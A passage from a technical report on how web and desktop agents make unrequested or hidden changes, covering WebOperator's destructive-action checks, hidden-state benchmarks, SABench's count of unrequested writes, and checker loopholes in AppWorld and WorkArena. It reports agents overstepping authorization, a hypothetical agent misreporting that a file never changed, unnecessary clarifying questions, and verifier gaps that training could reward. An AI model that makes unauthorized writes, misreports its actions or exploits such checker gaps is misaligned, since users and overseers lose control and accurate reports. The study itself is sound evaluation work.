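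Sivonen's reading of the rule was better, since deleting a page is plainly more than retrieval, but Hansson more accurately described how developers had built the web. An agent's developer is in the same position as Google was, because the agent has to use existing websites, and the developer cannot undo a deletion by citing the standard.

### What "safe" means in the current standard

The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022), keeps the category of safe methods, which includes GET. Infusionsoft's *HTTP Methods*, a guide for developers, calls these methods "essentially read-only". The client (the browser or other program) sends such a request only to read something, on the assumption that no data on the server will change.

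This definition describes only what the client asks for. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* notes that a server may still log a safe request or count it in its statistics. Browsers nevertheless rely on the definition when they fetch pages in advance, as the accelerator did.

An idempotent request has the same effect however many times the client sends it, but it may not be safe. Bicking's example is a link that deletes item 10, since repeating the request deletes nothing more. A link that moves an item up one place in a list is neither safe nor idempotent, because each request moves the item further. An agent that reloads that link's address to check its work would change the list again.

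### How WebOperator explores a website

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) uses HTTP methods to help an agent decide whether it can still go back. The agent explores a website as a tree, where each node is a page in a particular state and each branch is an action. At every step, GPT-4o proposes up to three actions and scores how likely each is to help. The agent carries out one and saves others. If the chosen path turns out badly, it can return to an earlier page and try an alternative.

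Returning to an earlier page works only if that page still exists unchanged. The researchers therefore divide a website's state into two parts. Temporary state includes the contents of the open page, the scroll position and the open tabs. Persistent state includes data on the server, cookies and the browser's local storage. They call an action destructive if it changes persistent state, even when the change is harmless or is what the user asked for. The agent generally tries safe actions before destructive ones.

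WebOperator sorts the actions using two checks. It examines the control before the agent acts, and then the web requests that the action produced.

### The button check

Before acting, WebOperator considers the type of action and, for a click, the kind of element and its label. It applies these rules:

| Action | Classification before acting |
|---|---|
| Anything done while the user is not logged in | Not destructive |
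| Scrolling, changing tabs or choosing from a drop-down list | Not destructive |
| Typing without pressing Enter | Not destructive |
| Typing and then pressing Enter | Potentially destructive |
| Clicking a link or another element that is not a button | Not destructive |
| Clicking a button with a label such as "back", "search", "refresh" or "export" | Not destructive |
| Clicking a button that opens a pop-up or is disabled | Not destructive |
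| Clicking any other button | Potentially destructive |

One of the benchmark tasks is to set a user's GitLab status to "Resting due to leg injury". Under these rules, the agent can freely open the profile link and type the status, but it leaves the save button until later because the button counts as potentially destructive. This division makes sense for a form with an explicit commit.

The rules fit implicit commits poorly. Dihan and colleagues treat typing as changing only the page, and give toggling a checkbox as an example of a fully reversible action. Neither assumption holds in a self-saving spreadsheet or on a page of instant-apply controls. The exemption for users who are not logged in would also cover the hotel form that sends an email address to other companies as someone types it.

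### The request check

After an action, WebOperator examines the requests the browser sent. It treats a GET request as a sign that the action only retrieved data, and a POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE request as strong evidence that the action was destructive.

The researchers compared the two checks on WebArena, a benchmark made of working copies of websites. The request check confirmed only about 37 percent of the actions that the button check had flagged. The researchers conclude that the button check is useful but imprecise, and say they accepted the imprecision to keep it fast.

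The 37 percent measures how often the two checks agreed, not how often either was right. The request check counted a flagged button as destructive if it sent a harmless POST request and as safe if it changed data through GET, so the true share of destructive actions among those flagged could be higher or lower. The figure also leaves out actions that changed data without being flagged, which matter most for implicit commits.

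It is not entirely clear whether the request check applies to those actions. Dihan and colleagues introduce it as a test of any executed action, but in their results they describe it as confirming actions that the button check had already flagged. If it only confirms flagged actions, neither check would flag an agent that ticks an instant-apply checkbox, even if the browser visibly sent a PATCH request.

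### What happens after a destructive action

When the request check confirms a destructive action, WebOperator marks every earlier page in the tree as invalid. The current page becomes the new root, and the agent continues from there. After deleting a product from a shop, for instance, the agent can no longer plan to return to a page where the product still exists.

The reset also narrows the rest of the search. The agent discards its saved alternatives and, in the published algorithm, lowers the number it may save later by one, down to a set minimum. After a certain number of destructive actions, it starts to favor finishing the task over making another change.

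The reset corrects the agent's plan, but the website keeps whatever the action stored. The request's method also doesn't show who can see the change or what would remain after the agent changed it back. Adding an item to a shopping basket and emailing a customer might both use POST. WebOperator responds to both in the same way, even though the agent could easily remove the item but could not recall the email.

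### Benchmark results

WebArena contains 812 tasks on an online shop, a forum, GitLab, a store management system and a map. WebOperator, which uses tree search, completed 54.6 percent of them with GPT-4o and a limit of 20 steps per task. Three earlier agents that also used tree search and GPT-4o completed between 19.2 and 37.2 percent. Dihan and colleagues took the other agents' scores from earlier papers, and those agents had different step limits, although the conditions are described as identical. WebOperator's overall lead was small, since the best agent without tree search, ScribeAgent, completed 53.0 percent.

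WebOperator completed 63.6 percent of 129 tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses real websites, while the agent AgentOccam completed 48.8 percent. GPT-4o was already an older model when the paper appeared, so current agents may score quite differently.

Going back was often useful. About 40 percent of the tasks that WebOperator completed on WebArena included at least one return to an earlier page. To find out which parts of the system helped, the researchers built it up in stages on a smaller set of 155 tasks. The last five stages bear on going back safely:

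| Version of the agent | Tasks completed | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Several proposed actions, no tree search | 85 | 54.8% |
| With simple tree search | 80 | 51.6% |
| With handling of destructive actions, and addresses saved for returning to pages | 80 | 51.6% |
| With the full rules for choosing the next action | 91 | 58.7% |
| With returns rehearsed in a separate tab | 93 | 60.0% |

Simple tree search made the agent slightly worse. Adding the handling of destructive actions did not change the total number of successes, although it may have affected particular websites. Successes rose from 8 to 12 out of 19 on the forum and fell from 16 to 12 out of 26 on the map. The map is read-only, so the added handling had no real changes to deal with there. False alarms, the saved addresses or chance may explain the loss.

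The largest gain, 11 tasks, came with the rules for choosing the next action. Those rules postpone destructive actions but also determine when the agent should stop, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The researchers never tested the finished system with a single part removed, so the effect of removing the request check is unknown. The scores also measure only task completion, so an agent could save an unwanted value along the way and still succeed.

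### Implicit commits that the request check could catch

Dihan and colleagues reported no tests on autosave or instant-apply settings, so how their checks would perform there has to be inferred from the published rules.

The request check could help an agent distinguish Jira's autosave from Salesforce's pending edits. Suppose an agent types a trial title into a Jira task and then clicks an empty part of the page. The button check would pass both actions, because the agent didn't press Enter or click a button. But Jira saves the title when the agent leaves the field, probably through a POST or PUT request. If the request check also covered actions that the button check passes, the agent would learn that it could no longer cancel the edit. In Salesforce, the same click should send no such request, because the edit is still pending.

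Even here, the warning comes after the save. It could prompt the agent to restore the title and tell the user, but a colleague might see the trial title in the meantime.

### Searches that look like changes, and changes that look like searches

A search sent by POST would cause a false alarm. In *The HTTP QUERY Method*, Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026) explain that many websites use POST for searches, for example when the search terms are too long to fit in an address. Someone who does not know the server cannot tell from the request that it only retrieves data. WebOperator's button check would let a "Search" button through, but its request check would then treat the search as destructive. An agent that compared five products using such searches might discard its saved alternatives five times.

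The new standard addresses this with a method called QUERY. Like POST, it carries the search terms in the body of the request, but Reschke and colleagues define it as safe. WebOperator's check would let a QUERY request through because it flags only four other methods. However, the standard dates from June 2026, and websites that use POST for searches will keep causing false alarms until their developers change them.

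Tracking requests are harder to classify. If a visit-recording company receives a POST request whenever someone types, the agent might conclude that it has changed the hotel's data when it has not. That would be a false alarm for the search tree, but the user's email address may have gone to another company. To distinguish a change to the hotel's data from a disclosure to another company, the check would need to consider where a request went as well as its method.

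The opposite error occurs when a GET request changes something. The links that deleted Backpack pages in 2005 would pass WebOperator's first check because they were links, and its second because they sent GET requests. So would the voting and sign-out links that Bicking described. The agent would still treat the earlier pages as places it could return to, although one of them might no longer exist.

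### Saves that arrive late or without a request

Autosave creates a problem of timing. Suppose an agent types at time 0, and the page waits *d* seconds before it sends the save. The program that monitors the browser listens for *w* seconds after each action, and the agent's next action begins at time *g*, after the first listening period has ended. The program would then attribute the save as follows:

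$$
\text{action blamed} =
\begin{cases}
\text{typing}, & d \le w \\
\text{none}, & w < d < g \\
\text{the next action}, & g \le d \le g + w
\end{cases}
$$

Suppose the page saves 3 seconds after an edit and the program listens for requests for 1 second after each action. If the agent types a trial rent of $4,400 and starts scrolling 2.5 seconds later, the program will attribute the save to the scroll. WebOperator would still reset its tree, so it would not try to return to the old page. But an agent that learned from the result would treat scrolling as risky and still treat typing as safe. If the agent instead waited 8 seconds before scrolling, the save would fall between the two listening periods and the program would miss it.

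Listening longer would catch more late saves, but it would slow the agent down and pick up more unrelated requests. The program could also search each request for the value the agent had typed, much as Senol and colleagues searched for email addresses. That would connect the $4,400 to the right action even after a delay, unless the page encoded the value in an unfamiliar way.

Delayed effects caused problems for WebOperator even without autosave. In one failure that Dihan and colleagues report, the agent filled in the address, title and body of a forum post and submitted it. The server returned a general error message, which the researchers trace to the address field. Because the error appeared only after submission, the agent could not tell which step had caused it. It kept trying the same thing and failed the task.

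Some edits produce no new request. A page can open a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that the browser and server can exchange messages at any time. The browser normally opens it with a single GET request. After that, a live editor can send each change as a message, which has no HTTP method, so a check that looks only for POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE would miss every edit. A program can record the messages too, but no general rule distinguishes an edit from a cursor movement, so the program would have to parse each editor's own format.

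A page can also save a draft in the browser's local storage without contacting a server. A check based on requests cannot detect these saves, even though WebOperator's own definition of persistent state includes local storage.

### When checking or going back makes a change

WebOperator also explores in ways that could commit changes. When the language model proposes going to an address, the program can load it in a new tab to check whether it is valid. The tab uses the same login as the user's other tabs, and the program closes it after inspecting the page. The researchers say this leaves the main environment unchanged, which is true if websites follow the rule for GET.

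If the address were one of Backpack's old delete links, loading it would delete the page before the agent had chosen the action. This is the accelerator's mistake on a smaller scale, since WebOperator tests only addresses the model proposes, not every link on a page. Websites may find it harder to prevent, though. The accelerator labeled its advance requests, so a server could refuse them, but a page loaded in an ordinary tab would presumably look like a normal visit.

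Backtracking carries a similar risk. WebOperator returns to an earlier point in the task by opening a saved address in a separate tab and repeating the later steps, including any typing. Before each step, it compares part of the page with a stored copy and stops if they differ. Dihan and colleagues describe this procedure as a reliable backup for when the checks miss a destructive action. It can stop the agent from continuing on a page that has visibly changed, but it cannot undo a save the website has already made.

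On a page that saves automatically, the rehearsal could save the trial value again. Suppose the agent has tested the $4,400 rent and a colleague has since restored the $4,000. To return to the point just after its test, the agent opens the budget in a separate tab. The rent matches its stored copy, so it types 4,400 again. If the next part of the page looks different, the agent closes the tab and treats the attempt as having changed nothing, but the page may already have saved the $4,400.

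## Experiments on whether models can track what the screen does not show

When WebOperator returns to an earlier page, it compares part of the page with a stored copy, so it can detect only differences that appear on the screen. The screen may barely show whether a program has saved a change. Suppose an agent types a trial sentence into a report in an editor that marks unsaved changes with an asterisk in the title bar. Pressing Ctrl+S removes the asterisk and changes nothing else in the window, so a screenshot of the text area alone looks the same before and after the save.

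Suppose the agent then opens the stored file in a preview window. The preview shows the trial sentence if the agent saved it, and the old text if it did not. This is state aliasing, as in the shared sheet where the agent's undo erased a colleague's correction.

Two 2026 benchmarks bear on whether AI models can track such differences. StateAliasBench tests whether models can predict an action's result when the screen omits something important. Desktop-Delta Bench tests whether they can work out from screenshots what happened on a computer.

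### Predicting the next screen

*The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) introduces StateAliasBench, a test of world models for graphical user interfaces (GUIs). These models predict the screen that an action would produce, so an agent can use them to compare actions before taking one. This would be especially useful where commits are implicit, because predicting an edit changes no stored data. But most of these models receive only the current screen and the proposed action, so they cannot distinguish a saved file from an unsaved one that looks the same.

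The paper defines aliasing in terms of histories. A history $h$ is the sequence of screens and actions so far, $O(h)$ is the screen at its end, and $P_h^a$ gives the probability of each possible next screen if the agent takes action $a$. Two histories, $h^A$ and $h^B$, are aliased if

$$O(h^A) = O(h^B) \quad\text{and}\quad P^a_{h^A} \ne P^a_{h^B} \ \text{ for at least one action } a$$

In this report's example, one history includes Ctrl+S, the other does not, and $a$ is opening the preview. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, described this idea in the early 1990s as perceptual aliasing.

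StateAliasBench contains 800 "strict pairs", built from 25 templates by running real Android apps. In each pair, two different histories lead to the same screen, but the same next action has a different outcome after each. There are 200 pairs for each of four kinds of hidden state.

| Hidden state | Example of two histories | Shared next action | Two outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a file is | The agent confirms moving a file, or cancels | Search for the file | The file appears, or there are no matches |
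| What the clipboard holds | The agent copies one text or another, then opens a blank note | Paste | One text or the other |
| The order of a list | The agent adds the same songs in different orders | Open the queue | One order or the other |
| The time left on a timer | The agent starts equally long timers at different times | Wait, then open the notifications | The timer has gone off, or has not |

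Some templates test whether a model can identify which actions do not change the hidden state. In one, the agent copies a line of text and then edits the original. Pasting still produces the line as it was when copied.

The file templates come closest to comparing a saved edit with an unsaved one, because the agent commits a change in one history and withdraws it in the other. However, the commit is explicit because the agent has to confirm the move.

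The researchers checked that models given only the screen and the action could not tell the two histories in a pair apart. The complete requests each model received in this condition were identical for both histories in all 800 pairs. The researchers also replayed both histories of one pair from every template three times. All 150 runs ended as expected, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the different outcomes.

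### Why the screen alone is not enough

In a strict pair, the screen $o$ and action $a are the same in both cases, but the correct outcomes $y^A$ and $y^B$ differ. A deterministic predictor $f$ makes the same prediction, $f(o,a)$, in both cases, so it can be right in at most one. A larger or better-trained model has the same problem, because its input lacks the information that distinguishes the two cases.

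StateAliasBench counts a pair as solved only if the model predicts both outcomes correctly. A deterministic predictor that uses only the screen must therefore score 0 percent, although it may get up to half of the individual outcomes right. A predictor that picks at random, choosing the first outcome with probability $q$ and the second with probability $1-q$, would solve a pair with probability $q(1-q)$, which is at most a quarter.

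A model can instead assign a probability to each possible outcome. Log loss, a common score for such forecasts, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. It is zero if that probability was 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Suppose the agent is equally likely to have saved the report or not, and the forecaster gives probability $q$ to the trial sentence appearing in the preview. Its average loss is

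$$L(q) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln q - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$, where it is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A forecaster that assigned 90 percent probability to either outcome would have an average loss of 1.20. One that had the full history could reach zero, because the history includes whether the agent pressed Ctrl+S.

The loss of $\ln 2$ comes from lacking one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question such as "Did the agent save?" The loss is lower if one answer is much more common than the other. If a program had saved in 90 percent of such cases, the best forecast from the screen alone would have an average loss of about 0.33. *The GUI Is Not the State* gives a general formula for outcomes that are uncertain or partly overlap, in which the unavoidable extra loss equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the two sets of probabilities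 differ.

### What happened when the models received more information

The researchers tested two world models, Code2World-8B and gWorld-8B, which write the predicted screen as web page code. Besides the screen alone, they tried three kinds of additional information:

- the full history of screens and actions;
- the true hidden state, which the researchers had recorded from the apps and the system;
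- a recovered state, which another model had inferred from the history.

The table gives the percentage of pairs solved, first for Code2World and then for gWorld.

| Hidden state | Screen only | Full history | True state | Recovered state |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Where a file is | 0 / 0 | 2 / 14 | 85 / 93 | 80 / 84 |
| Clipboard | 0 / 0 | 51 / 46 | 100 / 98 | 85 / 84 |
| Order of a list | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1.5 | 84 / 84.5 | 71.5 / 68 |
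| Time left on a timer | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 95 / 100 | 81 / 86.5 |

The zeros in the first column result from the benchmark's design and don't measure the models' ability. They do show why scoring predictions in pairs matters. From the screen alone, gWorld predicted 42 percent of the individual file outcomes correctly, so a test that scored each prediction separately would have given it considerable credit.

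The poor results with the full history are more surprising, since the history includes the tap that confirmed or canceled the move. The paper splits a model's loss, beyond that of the best possible forecast from the full history, into two parts:

$$\text{extra loss} = \delta + \varepsilon$$

Here $\delta$ is the error caused by information missing from the model's input, and $\varepsilon$ is the error caused by using the input badly. The full history reduces $\delta$ to zero, so the remaining failures come from $\varepsilon$. Adding the history even lowered Code2World's score on individual file outcomes, from 29 to 12 percent. The clipboard may have been easier because the text to paste often appears word for word in the history.

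These models are small, and gWorld's developers had already acknowledged its reliance on a single screen as a limitation. A larger model trained on long histories might do much better. Even a model with only 2 billion parameters learned to extract most of the hidden information from the histories. The researchers trained it on 2,538 histories to write a short record of the hidden state, such as whether a file exists in its old and new folders. It got the whole record right for 89 percent of the histories in the strict pairs.

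The recovered records raised the average share of solved pairs to 79 percent for Code2World and 81 percent for gWorld. But the researchers did more than pass on the record. A fixed program first worked out what the next action would do. For an active timer with $r$ seconds left and a wait of $\Delta$ seconds, it applied the rule

$$
\text{outcome} =
\begin{cases}
\text{gone off}, & \Delta \ge r \\
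\text{running, with } r-\Delta \text{ seconds left}, & \Delta < r
\end{cases}
$$

The program then described the screen for the world model to draw, including the words "Time's up" and a Stop button. When the researchers supplied a recovered record without this help, the models solved at most 12.5 percent of the file pairs and none of the timer pairs. The high scores therefore show mainly that the models could draw the right screen once a program had worked out what belonged on it.

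The small model's instructions also helped it by naming the kind of hidden state to look for, such as the clipboard or a timer. An agent using unfamiliar software has no such hint, and may not realize that it needs to know whether the program has saved. Unfamiliar apps also caused more errors than long histories did. The small model got 80 percent of records right when the researchers changed the apps, and 85 percent when they added up to 32 actions to the history.

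### The effect on working agents

The researchers then tested the recovered records with two agents on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks. When an agent used the world model Code2World, it proposed three actions, Code2World drew the screen each would produce, and the agent chose one. Only Code2World received the recovered record.

| Agent | Tasks completed alone | With Code2World | With Code2World and the recovered state |
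|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 68 | 70 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48 | 52 | 55 |

The paper reports relative gains of 66 and 75 percent from the recovered state. These figures are large because the paper measures them against the small improvement from adding Code2World. In absolute terms, the agents completed two and three more tasks.

With the recovered state, Qwen3-VL-8B completed three more tasks (deleting a file, moving a file and saving a copy of a receipt) and still completed every task it had completed before. If the recovered state had no effect and each changed result was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all three would be gains with probability $(1/2)^3$, or one in eight. This is weak evidence that the recovered state helps, although it is encouraging that all three tasks involve files, one of the four kinds of hidden state.

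Without the recovered state in the paper's deletion task, Code2World predicted a screen containing a file with a name similar to the target's. The agent swiped up to look further and ran out of steps before finding the right file. With the recovered state, the prediction no longer included the misleading file, and the agent used the search function instead. The recovered record contained only the fact that the target file still existed, so the improvement in this case didn't depend on the ability that matters most for a trial edit, which is remembering a change the agent had made.

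### Errors an agent could have avoided

The failures on StateAliasBench do not show that agents would make the same mistakes. A world model has to predict from the input it receives, but an agent that is unsure whether it moved a file can open the folder and check.

Hidden state still limits what an agent can achieve. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ideal agents, one that relies only on its past observations and actions and one that also has privileged information about the system. The first can never do better on average than the second, and it generally does worse when the best action depends on something its observations do not reveal.

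Jin and colleagues therefore judge an agent against the best choice available with the information it had. In practice, the standard is what human experts do with the same information. This is a fair way to assign responsibility for an implicit commit. An agent could not have known that a colleague had just corrected the rent on a sheet it had not reopened. But if it typed a trial rent into a program that it knew saved automatically, and later told the user that the stored file had never changed, it could have avoided that error because its own history contradicted the claim.

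### Reconstructing what happened from screenshots

An agent that has lost track of its earlier actions might try to reconstruct them from old screenshots. Desktop-Delta Bench gives some idea of how well that would work. Pillai and colleagues based it on the division of desktop state introduced earlier, into visible, hidden, persistent, process and task parts. They recorded people doing 50 office tasks on Linux, including every mouse and keyboard action, and made 2,013 test items from the recordings. Eight models were tested in July 2026.

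In 463 of the items, a model has to put three screenshots in chronological order. In 105 of these, one screenshot comes from a different recording, and the model has to identify it and order the other two. The prompt does not indicate which kind of item it is, so a random guess among the 12 possible answers would be right 8.3 percent of the time.

Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best score both on items without a stray screenshot (65.1 percent) and on items with one (65.7 percent). Claude Opus 4.8 was better at spotting the stray, which it did in up to 97.1 percent of cases, but in that same test it got the whole answer right only 51.4 percent of the time. So when it found the stray, it ordered the other two screenshots correctly in about 53 percent of cases, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

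Some models tended to repeat the order in which they received the screenshots. The screenshots were shuffled so that each order was about equally common, but between 38 and 46 percent of the wrong answers from GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3 kept the order A, B, C, while 2 to 6 percent reversed it. Among the four commercial models, between 13 and 20 percent of wrong answers kept the order.

An agent normally receives its screenshots in the right order, so this reliance on position would often go unnoticed. But if the program running the agent inserted an old screenshot after a new one, the model might take the old value for the current one.

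The other 1,550 items show the screen before and after a single action, and the model has to identify the action. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of a model's "drag" answers that were right, with recall $R$, the share of actual drags that it found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The best F1 was 0.96 for clicks and 0.76 for drags. The click score is less impressive than it looks because 71 percent of the items are clicks, so a model that always answered "click" would have an F1 of 0.83 (precision 0.71, recall 1).

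Keyboard commands were harder still. The best F1 was 0.66, and no model named the exact keys in more than 46 percent of cases. This category includes shortcuts such as Ctrl+S, so it matters most for an agent trying to tell whether it saved a file. For typed text, the best model reproduced the exact wording 84 percent of the time. The scores may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers allowed up to three retries per item and kept the best result.

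### The cases that Desktop-Delta Bench leaves out

Reconstructing a silent save would probably be harder than these scores suggest. Pillai and colleagues kept only items with one defensible answer, which reduced the before-and-after pairs from 2,732 to 1,550. They dropped pairs in which the second screenshot did not clearly reflect the action. This was reasonable for a fair test, but it would also exclude any save that caused no visible change.

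The same rule would exclude an ordinary sequence in which an agent tries a change and then undoes it. Three screenshots of the budget might show totals of $9,700, $10,100 and $9,700 again. If the first and last look identical, nobody can tell from the images which came first, so the reviewers would have had to discard the set. A model with a perfect score on the benchmark might therefore still be unable to distinguish a budget that an agent had never touched from one that it had changed and restored.

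Ten of the 50 recordings focus on hidden state, including tasks that involve saving and reopening a document. Only one concerns autosave, in a browser form that the person checks before submitting. Without a description of the task, Gemini 3.6 Flash correctly ordered the screenshots from these ten recordings 63 percent of the time, about the same as its overall result. The hidden state evidently left enough visible clues in the chosen screenshots. The model did worse, at 48 percent, on recordings in which the instructions or conditions changed partway through.

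StateAliasBench does not isolate autosave either. Its file templates depend on whether the agent confirmed an operation, and none tests whether an edit was saved after a delay. So neither benchmark measures how often an agent types into a self-saving page and later wrongly believes the edit was never saved.

### What an agent has to remember

After an undo, a new screenshot shows the restored value but not how it came to be there. An agent that may need to explain or repair a trial should therefore record some facts as it acts:

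- what the field contained before the edit, including any formula;
- the trial value, and when the agent entered and removed it;
- whether it pressed a save command, and any sign that the software had saved by itself;
- each click on a switch, including clicks that it later reversed;
- any personal information that it typed and then deleted, and on which site.

For the rent trial, the record might show that the agent changed the rent from $4,000 to $4,400 at 9:08, that the file had AutoSave on, and that the agent restored the old value eight seconds later. From this record, the agent could tell the user that the file had probably held the wrong total for a few seconds and warn that a colleague might have seen it.

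The results from StateAliasBench suggest that a short record like this is more useful than a long series of old screenshots, at least for small models. They also suggest that the record should state the consequence of an event as well as the event itself. For example, a note that closing the file will not discard the trial may help more than a note that AutoSave was on.

The agent should write the record when it acts, because the Desktop-Delta Bench results give little reason to trust a later reconstruction. Some systems shorten an agent's history to save space, and a summary such as "checked the rent, no changes made" would erase the agent's only evidence of the trial. Even a complete record covers only the agent's own actions, so the agent has to check the software to find out whether a delayed save succeeded or whether a colleague edited the same cell in the meantime.

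## Benchmarks that count changes nobody asked for

An agent's own record of a trial helps it explain the trial to its user, but researchers measuring how often agents change things without permission need evidence that doesn't depend on the agent. They look for unrequested writes, which are changes to persistent state that the user's instruction did not authorize.

A benchmark can find unrequested changes in two main ways. It can use a state diff, which compares the stored data before and after a task. It can also check each write in the action trace, the ordered record of everything the agent did, against the instruction.

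### A switch turned off and on again

Suppose a user asks an agent whether a project sends weekly summary emails. The agent finds a switch with a vague label, turns it off to see what changes on the page, and turns it on again. Because the switch takes effect at once, the agent has changed the project's settings twice when the user asked only for information.

Let $S_0(x)$ and $S_1(x)$ be the stored values of a record $x$ before and after the task. The state diff is the set of records whose values differ:

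$$\Delta = \{\, x : S_0(x) \ne S_1(x) \,\}$$

The switch is on at both times, so the diff is empty. The other method compares $W$, the list of writes in the trace, with $A$, the set of writes that the instruction authorizes. It flags any write in $W$ that is not in $A$, and here it flags both writes.

| Method | What it finds |
|---|---|
| State diff of the settings | Nothing |
| State diff that includes the system's log of changes | Two new log entries |
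| Check of every write in the trace | Two unrequested writes |

The trace check also has a weakness, because someone has to decide which actions are writes. A call to a tool named "cancel series" is clearly a write, but a mouse click may appear in the trace only as a position on the screen. Neither method shows whether a summary email failed to go out while the switch was off.

### Checking every write in a simulated office

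*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a benchmark that checks every write. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets, and each specifies which writes the user's request authorizes. The model receives the request, the contents of the simulated office, and tools for actions such as replying to an email or canceling a meeting.

Afterward, a program extracts the successful writes from the trace and replays them to check whether the model met the task's goal. It then compares those writes with the authorized ones. The only extra write it allows is marking an email as read when the model does something else with that email, such as replying.

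The researchers built traps into the tasks, such as two emails that fit the same description. In one task, the user asks the model to answer a client's urgent complaint about a software timeout while a support ticket about the same problem is open. Four of the 11 models replied to the client but also added a comment to the ticket, and a test that checked only for the reply would have counted this as a success.

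Each model attempted each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. Unrequested writes occurred in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of those that met the goal. The models differed widely, as these six show (in percent of runs):

| Model | Met the goal | Made an unrequested write | Made one that outsiders could see |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5 | 25.9 | 14.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6 | 23.9 | 10.4 |
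| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 13.4 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5 | 12.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal about equally often, but DeepSeek made unrequested writes three times as often, a difference that a success rate alone would not show. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of unrequested writes, but it also had the highest rate of asking an unnecessary question instead of doing the work, at 17 percent of the tasks with clear instructions.

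### Why the rate falls to 4.1 percent on clear tasks

In 45 of the tasks, the request is ambiguous. The user might ask the agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when two emails fit. The agent should ask which one, so SABench authorizes no writes. These tasks also have no goal to check, so SABench counts every run as meeting the goal, even if the model guessed.

| | Ambiguous tasks | Clear tasks | All tasks |
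|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Runs | 495 | 1,716 | 2,211 |
| Runs counted as meeting the goal | 495 | 1,477 | 1,972 |
| Of those, runs with an unrequested write | 192 | 60 | 252 |
| Share | 38.8% | 4.1% | 12.8% |

Most of the 12.8 percent therefore comes from models that guessed when they should have asked. The 4.1 percent is a better estimate of how often a model follows a clear instruction and also changes something else.

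Unrequested writes were much more common in failed runs. By subtraction, they occurred in 85 of the 239 failed runs on clear tasks, or about 36 percent. In some of these runs, a single mistake probably counted twice. For example, a reply to the wrong email both misses the goal and is an unrequested write.

The researchers caution that their measure shows whether a model stayed within its authorization, not whether it did harm. Counting only the writes that outsiders could see lowers the overall rate from 15.2 to 7.6 percent. People also disagree about what a request permits. Three people judged 106 writes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts and reached a clear majority on only 78, although they agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those.

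SABench would flag the agent that turned the switch off and on, but it might count one unrequested write instead of two. Its formula identifies each write by the tool, action, object and changed fields, but not their new values, and counts matching writes once.

### Comparing the stored data before and after

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, used state diffs instead. They built working copies of four business services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar) and gave agents 224 tasks to do by writing code that sends requests to these copies. The test environment takes a snapshot of the stored data before and after each task and lists every record the agent added, deleted or modified.

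Each task has a list of expected changes. Any other change counts as a side effect, except in fields the task ignores, such as the time of a record's last update. If $a$ is an expected change, $\text{sat}(a)$ is 1 when it occurred and 0 when it did not, and $\text{clean}$ is 1 only if there were no side effects, the score for a task is

$$s = \text{clean} \cdot \sum_a \text{sat}(a)$$

In one task, the agent must delete a misfiled copy of a document and, if the other copy mentions Argentina, tag that copy. An agent that did both correctly but also renamed an unrelated folder would score zero. If it then restored the folder's name, it would presumably get full marks, because only the update time would differ.

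A state diff is useful when an agent can complete a task in many ways, because nobody has to predict which steps it will take. It can also detect lasting changes that the test's designers didn't anticipate. But Pysklo and colleagues leave notifications out of their copies of the services because the agent cannot see them. If an agent tries a change and then reverses it, the only lasting effect may be a notification to a colleague, which this test would not record.

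The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, earned 88.1 percent of the available points and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, earned 38.0 percent. These scores combine unfinished work with side effects, so they don't show how common side effects were.

### Side effects that existing checkers miss

A checker can also miss changes that are still there at the end of a run. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested the checkers that two well-known benchmarks use to decide whether an agent succeeded. He took correct runs, added one unrequested change to each, and confirmed from the stored data that the change had happened. He then ran the benchmark's checker to see whether it detected the change.

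AppWorld simulates everyday apps. In one of its tasks, the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who owe money for a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich's edited run sent four by repeating one, and the checker passed the run because it matched requests to people without counting them. Another group of tasks also passed runs that added the same song to a queue twice. Adding a simple count fixed both problems.

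Agents sometimes repeat requests like this. Of 249 AppWorld runs from 2024 that created a payment request, 29 sent an identical request again, but all 29 failed the task. Developers use these checkers to reward agents during training. According to Abrich, three published training methods would give the run with the duplicate payment request the same reward as the correct run.

WorkArena tests how agents fill in forms in the business software ServiceNow through a browser. A script in the page sets a warning flag if the agent changes a field the task did not mention. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When Abrich ran the checker only once, after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs in which the agent had filled in an extra field.

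He then ran the checker after every field, and the result depended on the kind of field and when the agent filled it in:

| Extra field | When the agent filled it in | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Any kind | First | 12 | The checker caught it |
| Drop-down list | Last | 4 | The checker caught it |
| Text, or a link to another record | Last | 8 | The checker missed it |

Abrich attributes this to the timing of the signal that triggers the script's flag. A drop-down list sends the signal as soon as someone chooses an option, but a text field sends it only when the cursor leaves the field. If the agent fills in the text field last, the cursor stays there until the agent clicks Submit, and the new page then erases the flag before the checker reads it. A version of the checker that stored the flag outside the page failed all 12 edited runs and passed all 12 correct runs.

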